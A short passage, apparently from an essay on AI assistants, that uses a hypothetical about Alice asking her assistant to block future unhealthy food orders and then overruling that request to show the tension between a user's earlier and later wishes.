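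Even when a request is clear, people can disagree about whether the user's earlier or later wishes should take priority. In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would mean that her earlier request gave her no protection.
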